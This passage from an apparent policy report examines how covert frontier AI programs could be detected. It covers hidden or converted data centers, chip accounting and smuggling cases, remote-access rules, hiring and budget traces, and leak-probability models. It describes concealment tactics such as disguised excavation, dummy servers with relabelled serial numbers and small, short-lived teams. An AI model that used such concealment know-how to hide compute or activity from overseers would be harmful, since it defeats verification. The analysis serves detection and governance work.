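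Ordinary business arrangements can have the same effect. At Abilene, Crusoe develops the site, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. The developer Vantage is building OpenAI's second Texas site under the name "Frontier". The user may be unclear even when the owner is obvious. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, as only a "speculative" user of Google's own data center. Companies also control what outsiders see inside their buildings. Elon Musk and his team reviewed a video tour of Colossus before its release and had parts of it blurred, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories*.

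Some developers reportedly try to hide the location as well. AI-Radar, a news summary site, reports that the former cryptocurrency miner Applied Digital is building a 430 MW data center at an undisclosed location to avoid press attention and protests. The report has no independent confirmation, but the motive is plausible. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* notes that Lordstown, Ohio, has banned future data centers. AI-Radar expects land and planning records to reveal a site this large eventually, so secrecy would mainly leave residents less time to organise.

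Shell companies and non-disclosure agreements hide a project much better from neighbours, journalists and competitors than from the company's own government. The public would therefore learn more than national intelligence agencies would from a ban on non-disclosure agreements with local officials. Foreign governments might also benefit, since they can read the local newspapers.

### Building underground

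Putting a data center underground would hide the halls, the racks and perhaps the substation, but not the waste heat. The builders would also have to put the excavated rock somewhere, which would leave a trace that building an ordinary data center does not.

Koopmanschap and Barten give a figure of 2,000 square metres of computers for a 10 MW site. A program with 500,000 H100e on recent Nvidia chips needs a little over 400 MW, so at the same density it would occupy roughly 80,000 square metres. If the halls were five metres high, the builders would have to remove about 400,000 cubic metres of rock. At ten cubic metres a lorry, that is 40,000 loads, or about 110 a day for a year. Denser racks would reduce the total, while corridors and cooling plant would increase it.

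A state could avoid much of this by using an existing mine or tunnel, or it could claim the digging was for something else, such as a metro line or a command bunker. Observers would then know about the excavation but misunderstand its purpose. Disguising the purpose is more realistic than hiding the lorries, and it would work best at a site that already had a reason for heavy power lines and cooling equipment.

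### Converting an existing plant

Converting an existing building is a more serious problem for outside observers because it skips the construction stages that give the most warning. Colossus 1 occupies a former Electrolux factory, so xAI did not have to clear land or put up a shell. The site was running in September 2024, four months after the first mobile generators arrived. However, nobody was trying to disguise the project. The factory also needed so much extra power that xAI brought in rows of turbines and the utility built new substations.

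A heavy-industry plant may already have the power a data center needs. Epoch AI expects another of OpenAI's data centers, at Lordstown, to draw electricity from the grid because the Foxconn plant there already has a connected substation. An aluminium smelter would hide a data center even better, because its large grid connection and constant load would not attract attention. The main outdoor changes would be new cooling equipment and backup generators, which might appear only a few months before the computers started running.

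The disguise would be harder to maintain than to set up. A smelter that used as much electricity as before but no longer took in ore or shipped metal would puzzle its suppliers and customers. A state could keep part of the plant running, but the computers would then need additional power. Satellites might still detect the conversion, but only if somebody was already checking industrial sites for new cooling equipment, and the warning time would probably fall from over a year to a few months. A conversion seems easier to hide than a new underground complex of the same size.

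### The military complex in Beijing

China is building a military complex in southwest Beijing, and Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, has suggested that it could conceal an AI program. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* summarises *Financial Times* reporting that the complex covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the area of the Pentagon, and shows signs of underground construction. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The article is Webster's personal opinion.

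He accepts that the site is probably a hardened command center but argues that this would make it good cover, because its military purpose explains the guards and the digging. The site has room to expand, and a nearby lake could cool the computers and partly mask their heat. He also thinks China would want one enormous campus because splitting a training run between distant sites slows it down.

All this shows that the complex might be a suitable place for a secret data center, not that one is there. Webster acknowledges that his "preliminary, non-specialist review" found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing. He adds that a government committed to a covert program would conceal the evidence, which is true but applies equally to every other large military site in China. An observer who treated missing evidence as support for the theory could never discover that it was wrong.

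The lake is the easiest part of the argument to test. A program with 500,000 H100e would release more than 400 MW of heat. If all of that heat stayed in a million cubic metres of water, the water would warm by about 8°C a day. A real lake would lose heat faster as it warmed, and a larger one would warm more slowly. The lake could replace the cooling towers, but an infrared camera might still detect the warm water. The Federation notes that the company SatVu launched a thermal imaging satellite in March 2026 with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. A normal lake temperature would be evidence against a huge data center that relied on the lake for cooling, but would not rule out a small one or one still under construction.

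More photographs of the surface are unlikely to show what the complex is for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes finding undeclared chips by combining public information with supply-chain tracking, power monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspicious site at short notice. China would have to agree to an inspection of its military headquarters, but other governments could look for chip deliveries and unusual power use without its permission.

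## Chip purchases and smuggling

Chip deliveries are easier to trace than hidden buildings are to find, because a handful of companies make almost all advanced AI chips and record what they made and who bought it. Investigators can start with the seller instead of searching a whole country from above. Sales and customs records have helped them uncover large suspected smuggling operations into China, but often only after the chips were gone.

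### Why chips are traceable

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, but other companies make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, prints the circuits in some of the world's most advanced factories. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. TSMC also does much of the advanced packaging, which joins the memory and the processor into one unit. Firms such as Dell and Super Micro then build the finished chips into servers.

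A buyer can give a false name, but it can't easily get a large batch of leading chips made without the companies that manufacture the chips, supply their memory and package them knowing that the batch exists. Each chip model needs a fixed amount of memory, so these companies' records can be checked against each other. If the memory makers shipped enough for a million chips and the packaging plants reported finishing half a million, the difference would need to be explained.

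The US government has barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and relies on companies in the supply chain to help enforce the ban. A 2025 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, set out extra checks for chip factories and packaging companies (*Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*).

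Chips become harder to trace after the first sale. Nvidia may sell to a server maker, which sells to a distributor, which sells to a cloud company in a third country. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) that the US Bureau of Industry and Security therefore had no reliable way of knowing where exported chips were supposed to be.

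### Chip accounting

In principle, an outsider could find a secret program by subtraction:

Chips unaccounted for = chips produced − chips located

Suppose that manufacturers have made chips worth 20 million H100e, slightly less than the world probably had at the end of 2025. A secret program has 500,000 of them and inspectors have found all the rest. With perfect records, the subtraction gives the right answer:

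20,000,000 − 19,500,000 = 500,000

Now suppose that the inspectors' figure for production is 2.5% too low:

19,500,000 − 19,500,000 = 0

The whole secret program has disappeared from the accounts. If the production figure were instead 2.5% too high, the gap would be a million H100e, and the inspectors might look for a second secret program that did not exist.

Broken chips make the accounting harder. CNAS guessed in 2023 that about 5% of Nvidia's A100 chips might fail each year in heavy use. The estimate is very rough because CNAS multiplied the manufacturer's figure by five, based on how an older chip had performed. At that rate, a million chips out of 20 million would fail each year, twice the number in the hidden cluster. Operators would repair or replace many of them, and inspectors would have to check that the rest were really scrap.

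CNAS proposed random inspections, which avoid subtracting one huge number from another. The government would keep a registry of chips and their owners, pick some at random, and tell the owners to produce them at short notice. The number of inspections depends on the total stock (S), the number of missing chips worth detecting (N) and the desired probability of picking at least one of them (p):

Inspections = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − N/S)

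If 500,000 of 20 million chips were missing, about 91 random inspections would give a 90% chance of picking at least one of them. If only 10,000 were missing, the same chance would take about 4,600 inspections. These are small numbers, but the method works only if the missing chips are on the registry and their owners cannot pass off something else as a missing chip.

Subtraction is more useful for a single company because the totals are smaller. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes reporting that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia checked the company's sites and found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for, and a 2.5% error in the import figure would explain only 3,400 of them. The gap is good evidence that chips were missing from those sites, but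 it can't show where they went.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

When CNAS made its estimate in 2023, there was little smuggling to measure. Its best guess was that smugglers would get hundreds of controlled chips into China that year, or plausibly the low thousands. It then simulated how many chips a concerted effort might smuggle, based on assumptions about how smugglers could buy them in other countries and how often they would succeed. It focused mainly on a range of thousands to tens of thousands a year, though some plausible assumptions gave hundreds of thousands. CNAS offered this forecast of capacity mainly as evidence that large-scale smuggling was possible.

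By 2025, when CNAS published *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, there were actual smuggling cases to study. The paper models two routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches of chips from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company abroad, buy large numbers of chips directly from server makers, and send some of them on to China. The paper's median estimate, extrapolated from reported cases, is that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024.

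CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock sellers claimed to have implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS considered these data patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI's 2026 analysis is the most recent of the three and covers smuggling through the end of 2025. Epoch estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. For the "diversion" estimate, it added up publicly alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, discounted them for false or exaggerated claims, and scaled up the total to account for undetected smuggling. For the "resale" estimate, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who bypass the market. The medians were about 530,000 H100 equivalents for diversion and 700,000 for resale. The combined estimate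 has a median of 660,000, roughly 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's.

| Estimate | What it counts | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2023 | Chips a concerted effort could smuggle in a year | Thousands to tens of thousands | Hundreds to hundreds of thousands |
| CNAS, 2025 | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 |
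| Epoch AI, 2026 | H100e smuggled through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The two estimates for 2024 agree fairly well, but Epoch borrowed much of its resale method from CNAS, so the agreement is less reassuring than it would be between independent estimates. Epoch's diversion estimate is more independent, but its weakness is that two cases, Megaspeed and a group of people linked to Super Micro, account for nearly 90% of the about 282,000 H100e in publicly alleged cases. Epoch allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China.

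The biggest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that observers have detected between 10% and 80% of all chip smuggling, with a median of 25%. It chose that median partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, where estimated detection rates are 25% and 33%, but there is no obvious reason why chip smuggling should have a similar rate. Measuring the actual rate would require knowing the total amount smuggled, which is what Epoch AI is trying to estimate.

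The market reports suggest that the 660,000 H100e are scattered, though they would be enough for a very large secret program if they were all in one place. The Chinese buyers described in the reports typically ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, with one order of 2,000. Another order, for $120 million of equipment, was so large that Nvidia staff inspected the equipment to make sure it was installed properly. Some buyers have also left records, and Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, reported on purchases by Chinese universities under US trade restrictions.

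Selling these chips is legal inside China, so smugglers' customers can advertise what they have and talk to reporters. A secret state program would have no reason to do either. The resale estimate includes an allowance for private deals, but the evidence behind it comes mostly from sellers trying to attract buyers.

### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send American-made AI servers to China. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro Computer (Supermicro); Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who worked in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor prosecutors call a "fixer".

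The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers during 2024 and 2025, claiming to be their final user, and that a logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Prosecutors give a specific value only for the shipments between late April and mid-May 2025, which were worth at least $510 million. They allege that most of the company's orders went to China, but the often-quoted $2.5 billion is the value of everything it bought.

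The defendants allegedly prepared for inspections by filling a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers. Supermicro's compliance staff did an audit in August 2025, after the real servers had left. Prosecutors say that Sun and a broker later used a hair dryer to move serial-number labels onto dummies before a Commerce Department inspection. A surveillance camera recorded them. Random inspections are vulnerable to this because an inspector who only checks a serial number may approve a copy. Under CNAS's plan, inspectors would also look for signs of tampering, which would make the deception harder.

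Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court, according to *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Sun's plea does not establish their guilt. Supermicro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

Prosecutors say the conspiracy began around October 2023, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The public learned of the charges almost two and a half years after the conspiracy allegedly began, but officials were suspicious earlier. Epoch AI notes that the Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the Southeast Asian company long before prosecutors announced the case.

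### Megaspeed

The Megaspeed case shows how long an investigation can take even after officials have identified a company. The Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring chip sales. In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The following month, US agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took the lead. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) takes this timeline from a joint statement issued in November 2026, in which the two departments announced no charges.

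Journalists have used trade data to investigate chip purchases. Infobae's *Caso Nvidia* (2026) describes a *Financial Times* investigation which reported that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, imported $4.6 billion of hardware from an American manufacturer in the year to December 2025. It also cites a *Straits Times* report that Indonesian police had raided another subsidiary and found server racks with no AI chips in them. Empty racks are a more direct clue than customs forms, but finding them required access to the building.

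The "no sell" listing may not have stopped Speedmatrix from getting chips. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a *New York Times* report that Speedmatrix kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months afterwards, either from Nvidia or through other companies. Nvidia says it had permission from the Commerce Department. The *Times* also reported that the department's inquiry stalled after a lawyer for Nvidia intervened (Stanciuc, 2026, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*). The departments said their joint statement was partly a response to inaccurate reporting, and credited Commerce with the investigation.

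On 24 November 2026, news outlets reported that the Commerce Department had added Megaspeed and six affiliates to its Entity List over suspected diversion to China. American companies now need a government licence to sell technology to them (Bonifacic, 2026, *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*). Officials can add companies to the list without proving a crime in court. Megaspeed says it obeys all laws. Singapore has had its own investigation open since February 2025, but it concerns possible false declarations in server purchases.

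### Trackers in the boxes

US authorities have also hidden location trackers in some chip shipments. *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (Nusca, 2025) summarises a Reuters report that the trackers were usually in the packaging of servers from Dell and Super Micro. Some were as big as a smartphone and others were much smaller. Investigators used them to build cases against smugglers, and tracked only selected shipments already under investigation.

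A tracker can follow a shipment after its paperwork stops being accurate, but somebody has to suspect the buyer before placing one. If smugglers repack the servers, the tracker may stay with the old packaging, though its last position would still show investigators where the boxes had been.

CNAS's 2025 report recommends that chip designers add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. The government could require periodic proof as a condition of import. A single chip that stopped responding might be broken, but it would be hard to explain why thousands from the same customer had stopped. Unlike a tracker, the software would not require investigators to choose the right shipment in advance.

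### The Ministry of State Security

In 2023, CNAS thought that independent entrepreneurs were driving Chinese chip smuggling more than sophisticated state-backed networks were. In 2026, Buckley and Barnes reported for the *New York Times* that China's main spy agency, the Ministry of State Security, was running a campaign to acquire advanced chips. Their sources were anonymous current and former intelligence and security officials from governments in Asia, Europe and the United States.

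These officials say the campaign has been under way for at least two years. A team reporting directly to the minister, Chen Yixin, leads it. The campaign reportedly helps Chinese companies buy and smuggle chips, and the team also gathers intelligence about the semiconductor industry and its supply chains.

In April 2026, Chen wrote in a Communist Party journal about the struggle against foreign "blockades" and about technologies that China could not get by "asking, buying or pleading". This supports the claim that chips are a priority for the ministry, but it does not confirm the smuggling, since a minister could say the same about developing technology at home. The report's account of smuggling depends on the anonymous officials, who have given no evidence that outsiders could check.

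US officials also allege that the ministry worked with Alice Huang to spy on Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang. China calls the espionage claims "pure fabrication". MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* summarises CNN reporting that US officials disagree about the evidence that Chinese intelligence recruited her. The attorney general said investigators had not decided whether she was a spy.

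If the report is right, a secret Chinese program would have better help than an ordinary smuggler, because an intelligence service can provide front companies and advance knowledge of where export checks are weak. But more people abroad would have to handle the purchases, and foreign officials evidently learned a good deal about the campaign.

### Found, but late

Sales records, customs data, inspections and informants have eventually exposed smuggling worth billions of dollars, or at least raised serious suspicions about it. But detection takes time, and the delay matters more for early warning than for prosecution. The Supermicro charges came two and a half years after the conspiracy allegedly began, which would have given a buyer enough time to install the chips and use them for several training runs.

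Governments can treat evidence as a warning before a case goes to trial. US officials were suspicious of Megaspeed in 2024, and a classified report could have reached policymakers then. Officials seem to have lacked enough certainty or willingness to stop the sales. They were also short of money. CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, more than twice the Bureau of Industry and Security's $55 million annual enforcement budget. By November 2026, prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations.

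Even when investigators prove that servers were smuggled across a border, they may not learn which building the servers entered, who uses them, or for what purpose. The known cases would support a warning that China has much more compute than its legal purchases imply, but they are much weaker evidence that any of that compute belongs to a single secret program.

### Chips made at home

A state that makes its own chips can avoid foreign sellers. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC produces the Ascend AI chips that Huawei designs. TSMC has also made chips that ended up with Huawei, and in October 2024 it alerted the US government to a possible breach of export controls. SMIC would have no reason to report such a breach, and foreign governments cannot demand its sales records.

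Domestic production therefore makes the first number in the accounting formula much less certain. Outsiders have to estimate how many chips a factory starts and what share work. If they estimated that China had made a million H100e and the real figure was 25% higher, they would miss 250,000, nearly enough for another Colossus 1. They could try to narrow the error by tracking imports of memory and factory equipment, as long as Chinese companies still needed foreign suppliers for them.

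Chinese developers have mostly preferred Nvidia's chips. CNAS counted 22 notable AI models with known hardware that were developed entirely in China by early 2025, and only two of them were trained on Chinese chips. A program that relied on Huawei's chips would leave fewer sales records, but it would produce more waste heat because those chips need more power for the same capacity, as at Horinger.

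### Chips rented abroad

Renting compute is an even simpler way to use chips without appearing as the buyer. The chips can stay in a foreign data center, under the name of the company that bought them, while engineers in another country use them over the internet. Counting the buyer's purchases would not reveal who uses the chips, as with Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1.

Chinese companies have used this arrangement to access chips they could not legally import. For most of the period covered by the smuggling estimates, it was generally legal as long as neither the customer nor the use was prohibited. Epoch AI leaves it out of its figures for that reason, so even a perfect count of smuggled chips would understate the compute available to Chinese developers.

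Megaspeed rented computing capacity to Chinese companies, including Alibaba, one of its financial backers. Buckley and Barnes report that, through Alibaba, Megaspeed may have helped a laboratory linked to China's military. Alibaba calls any suggestion that it serves the military "groundless". Even if the claim were true, Megaspeed's purchase records would have shown only a Singaporean company buying chips. To find the laboratory, investigators would also have needed Megaspeed's customer list, and then Alibaba's.

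The United States moved to restrict these rentals in November 2026. A new rule requires a licence when a supplier knows that a data center will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company headquartered in China or certain other countries. That is the capacity of about 750 H100s, according to TechCrunch figures cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit applies to linked sites as a group and to access through an intermediary, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A company that already provides more than the limit has 90 days from 19 November to get a licence.

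At that threshold, a lawful rental large enough for frontier training should now leave a record with the US government. But the rule depends on data centers knowing who their customers are. It treats a refusal to provide customer information as a warning sign, but a front company can provide false information. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose posts or products to show people, and equipment used for them could later do other work.

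The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials see a higher risk of diversion there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centers there will also have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Comparing the two figures could reveal missing chips much sooner than either figure could alone. Epoch AI estimates that Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, which would need roughly 90 MW at the efficiency of OpenAI's Abilene site. A data center that declared those imports but never drew that much power would need to explain the discrepancy, even if the chips' serial numbers raised no concerns.

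## Staff, recruitment and spending

A program that rents its chips through a front company still needs people who know how to use them, and it has to pay everyone involved. This leaves traces, because candidates who turn down a job may know about the program and suppliers keep accounts. A state can suppress most of these traces more easily than a company can, but both depend on their staff keeping quiet.

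### What hiring gives away

Few people know how to build a frontier model, so an observer could start by watching them rather than looking for buildings. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which assumes the world has agreed to limit such work, proposes that intelligence agencies first identify the people and organisations most likely to break the limits. The agencies would then look for payments that suggest hiring or chip rentals, and talk to researchers and those close to them. The paper also suggests sting operations in which agents pose as recruiters for a covert project. A few well-publicised stings would make real recruitment harder, because candidates could not be sure who was making the offer.

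Job advertisements are the easiest trace to collect. A company with no known data center would deserve a closer look if it advertised for engineers who had kept tens of thousands of chips running together. Companies have good reasons to advertise despite this risk. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a forum post about how an AI company might hide very rapid progress, suggests that hiring is one reason companies don't work in secret today, since a famous product gives their jobs status and draws attention to vacancies. A company that already employs thousands can avoid advertising by moving its own engineers to the secret project. A state has a larger pool because it can also assign people from universities, military institutes and state-owned firms.

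The field is small, so former colleagues usually hear where a well-known researcher has gone. One departure means little, but it would be more significant if six experts on the same narrow subject left for unnamed employers in the same city. A state can disguise such moves at home by leaving a professor's name on the university website while he works elsewhere. It has much less control when it recruits abroad, where the candidates' employers and friends are free to talk.

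American defence contractors often say in job advertisements that applicants need a security clearance, which the government grants after vetting people who will see secrets. A run of these advertisements for machine-learning engineers suggests that the government is paying for AI work, but the work might be a frontier model or software for sorting drone footage. A state can avoid advertising by choosing people who already have clearances. A company working without the government doesn't leave this trace.

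A halt in specialists' publications is harder to disguise, because secrecy itself causes it. If an institute forbids its staff to publish, outsiders may wonder why all its experts on one subject stopped in the same year. A state could tell them to keep publishing on harmless topics, but this would take some of their time. In AI, a drop in publications is weak evidence of a secret program, because leading companies already withhold much of their research for commercial reasons. Someone who joins one may publish less without working on anything unusual.

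### Following the money

A program with 500,000 H100e of recent Nvidia chips would cost about $16 billion to build, assuming the same $38 billion per gigawatt used to estimate the cost of Colossus 1. Whether that spending would stand out depends on who is paying.

Listed companies publish their capital spending, which covers buildings and equipment. The total usually includes all their data centers, so a company as large as Amazon could add $16 billion over two years without revealing that the money was for a separate project. To spend that much, a smaller company would probably have to borrow or find investors. Buyers of a public bond receive a document describing the company and its plans, although the company may state only that the money is for general business purposes. The public learns less about a private loan, but the lender will want to know what it is financing.

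*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* gives $10–100 billion as its main guess for the cost of the rapid progress it describes. Private money can pay for projects that large. Energy companies spent $54 billion on the Gorgon gas project, and OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025. However, those backers knew what they were funding, and AI investors like to see users and revenue. The post suggests that a company could pay for the secret model by continuing to sell weaker ones. Its accounts would then look much like those of any other AI business.

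Buyers don't control their suppliers' accounts, which can reveal a large order. US accounting rules require a listed company to report any customer that provides at least 10% of its revenue, though not the customer's name. A large secret order might not reach that threshold at Nvidia, but it could at a small manufacturer of cooling equipment. A state can order its domestic suppliers to stay silent, but not a supplier listed on a foreign stock exchange.

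A state can more easily suppress public purchasing records. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a forum post named after anti-money-laundering checks, mentions a tool that people from Ukraine built for the government's procurement website to estimate the country's computing capacity. Officials running a secret program could keep its purchases off such a website, whereas a company has to rely on its suppliers to keep quiet.

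A government also has classified budgets. The United States publishes the total for its intelligence agencies, now roughly $100 billion a year, but very little about how they divide it. Spread over two years, the $16 billion program would take about 8% of each year's total. Somebody who saw only the total couldn't tell whether the money went to the program or to a new generation of spy satellites.

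A much larger program would be harder to fit into the intelligence budget. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* calculates that a national project could greatly increase the scale of training while using a smaller share of US GDP each year than NASA did during the Apollo program. NASA's budget peaked at roughly 0.75% of GDP, which would be over $200 billion a year today. A project near that limit would be affordable, but it would need about twice the entire intelligence budget. A government could reduce the new spending by taking over chips that companies had already bought, but the companies' customers would notice the missing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that putting existing compute under one organisation would bring forward increases in training scale by about a year.

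### The arithmetic of leaks

The AI company Conjecture has rules for handling information that could be dangerous if it spread. *Conjecture internal infohazard policy* justifies limiting access with a calculation. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is 74%. If each has a 95% chance, it falls to 21%.

The simple leak model adds time:

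Chance of no leak = (1 − p)^(N × t)

Here, N is the number of people who know the secret, t is the number of years they have to keep it, and p is each person's chance of leaking it in a given year. Suppose that p is 1 in 1,000, a figure chosen only for illustration. If 500 people have to keep the secret for two years, the chance that they all do is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so the chance of a leak is about 63%. With 50 people, the chance of a leak is about 10%.

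Shortening the program reduces the risk of a leak as much as shrinking the team does. If the 500 people had to keep the secret for only six months, the chance of a leak would be about 22%. A secret training run could therefore be over before anyone talked, even if the staff were no more discreet than usual.

The model assumes that everybody is equally likely to leak and that one person's decision doesn't affect another's. Real teams aren't like that. A dangerous test result might upset a dozen people at once, and one bitter employee could be a greater risk than a hundred contented ones. N should also count only those who know enough to reveal the secret. An electrician may know that a building uses a lot of power without knowing what the computers are doing. (N could fall sharply if AI systems replaced much of the research staff.)

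### Can anyone measure p?

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to estimate p from three secrets that had been exposed: PRISM, the US National Security Agency (NSA) internet surveillance program that Edward Snowden revealed; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left black men with syphilis untreated; and misleading forensic work at the FBI's laboratory. He wanted to show that supposed conspiracies such as a faked moon landing would have involved too many people to stay hidden.

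For each case, Grimes took a high estimate of the number of people involved and the years until exposure. He then assumed that the chance of exposure by that time was at least 50%, which gives a minimum for p. PRISM, with 30,000 people and six years, and Tuskegee, with 6,700 people and 25 years, both give about 4 in a million. The FBI case, with 500 people and six years, gives about 1 in 4,100. His formula differs slightly from the simple model, but the two give nearly the same results when leaks are rare. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, later fixed errors that matter when the size of the group changes but don't affect these estimates.

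The table puts his figures into the simple model. The last column uses the number of people whom Google credited for Gemini.

| Yearly leak chance per person | 50 people, two years | 500 people, two years | 1,254 people, two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (illustrative) | 10% | 63% | 92% |
| 1 in 4,100 (FBI laboratory) | 2% | 22% | 46% |
| 4 in a million (PRISM, Tuskegee) | 0.04% | 0.4% | 1% |

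All of Grimes's estimates are below 1 in 1,000, so the illustrative figure may make leaks look too likely. But his headcounts lower the estimates. For PRISM, he counts the NSA's entire staff of 30,000, most of whom probably knew nothing about it. If only 300 people knew, the same calculation gives about 1 in 2,400.

Hagen's *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022) raises a more basic objection, that Grimes used only secrets that came out, and nobody can count the ones that didn't. If nine other programs stayed hidden for every one like PRISM that came out within six years, the chance of exposure in that time would be 10% instead of 50%, and p would be about a seventh of Grimes's figure. Grimes concedes that his choice of cases may make p too high, but he thinks his generous headcounts more than compensate. He may be right, but he can't show it without knowing how many secrets stayed hidden.

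Hagen also objects that the three cases have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals, so their study is a strange example of a secret. Snowden took extraordinary risks, so his behaviour is a poor guide to what an ordinary employee would do. These criticisms seem right, and they mean the model has no trustworthy value of p. It can still show how much a program gains from being small and short, but not the odds of exposure for any particular program.

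Hagen also points out that a secret may need to last only until its keepers have achieved their aim. This point matters more for warning, because someone who reveals a two-year AI program in its third year exposes it too late to warn anyone.

### Who talks, and why

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample of 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020. Government bodies were responsible for the wrongdoing in 43% of them, and intelligence was the most common industry.

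At least 87% of the 30 whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, often mixed with others. At least a third had a grudge, and money played a part in 27% of cases. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, most often harassment or dismissal, and four received death threats.

The sample can't supply the missing value of p, because it leaves out everyone who knew a secret and said nothing. It also leaves out people whose reports achieved nothing, and it favours famous cases. Only 13% of the whistleblowers sought anonymity, which Beri and Baker attribute partly to this bias. The retaliation rate may be unrepresentative too, since a dismissal or a death threat helps to make a case famous. The finding about moral motives has some support from an earlier study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers, which found that their main motives were integrity, justice and altruism.

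The risk of exposure depends partly on what staff think of the program. Scher and colleagues argue that people involved in a secret training run might report it because they fear the result. This is plausible at a company whose engineers think management is being reckless, but less so in a state program whose engineers believe that a rival country is doing the same thing and must not get there first.

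Whistleblowers' warnings can also reach outsiders too late. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but half of those first reports went to somebody inside the organisation. In a secret program, an internal report would alert only the managers. Where Beri and Baker could date ongoing wrongdoing, it typically lasted about three years. A warning that took three years to arrive would come after several generations of AI models had already been developed.

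Beri and Baker recommend a dedicated office that would accept anonymous reports about AI, protect whistleblowers and pay them a share of any fine. America's financial regulators pay 10–30%. They suggest AI might need a higher share, because staff could be giving up extremely well-paid careers. The office would work best against companies, because a government is unlikely to reward someone for exposing its own secret program. A foreign government could offer protection, though, and Beri and Baker suggest special US visas for informants from abroad.

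A whistleblower also has to convince people. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* describes a hypothetical researcher who announces online that AI has begun to speed up AI research enormously. Many readers would dismiss this as hype, because companies make similar claims all the time. A commenter on the post suggests bringing proof, such as test logs or many internal messages. Copying those would make the leak more believable, but it would also make the leaker easier for the employer to catch.

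Inspectors could question staff rather than wait for someone to come forward. Baker and colleagues note that employees might reveal violations by accident, and suggest limiting questions to an agreed subject so that the interviews don't expose unrelated secrets. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility. Interviews would be more useful if lie detectors were more reliable.

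### The Shenzhen laboratory

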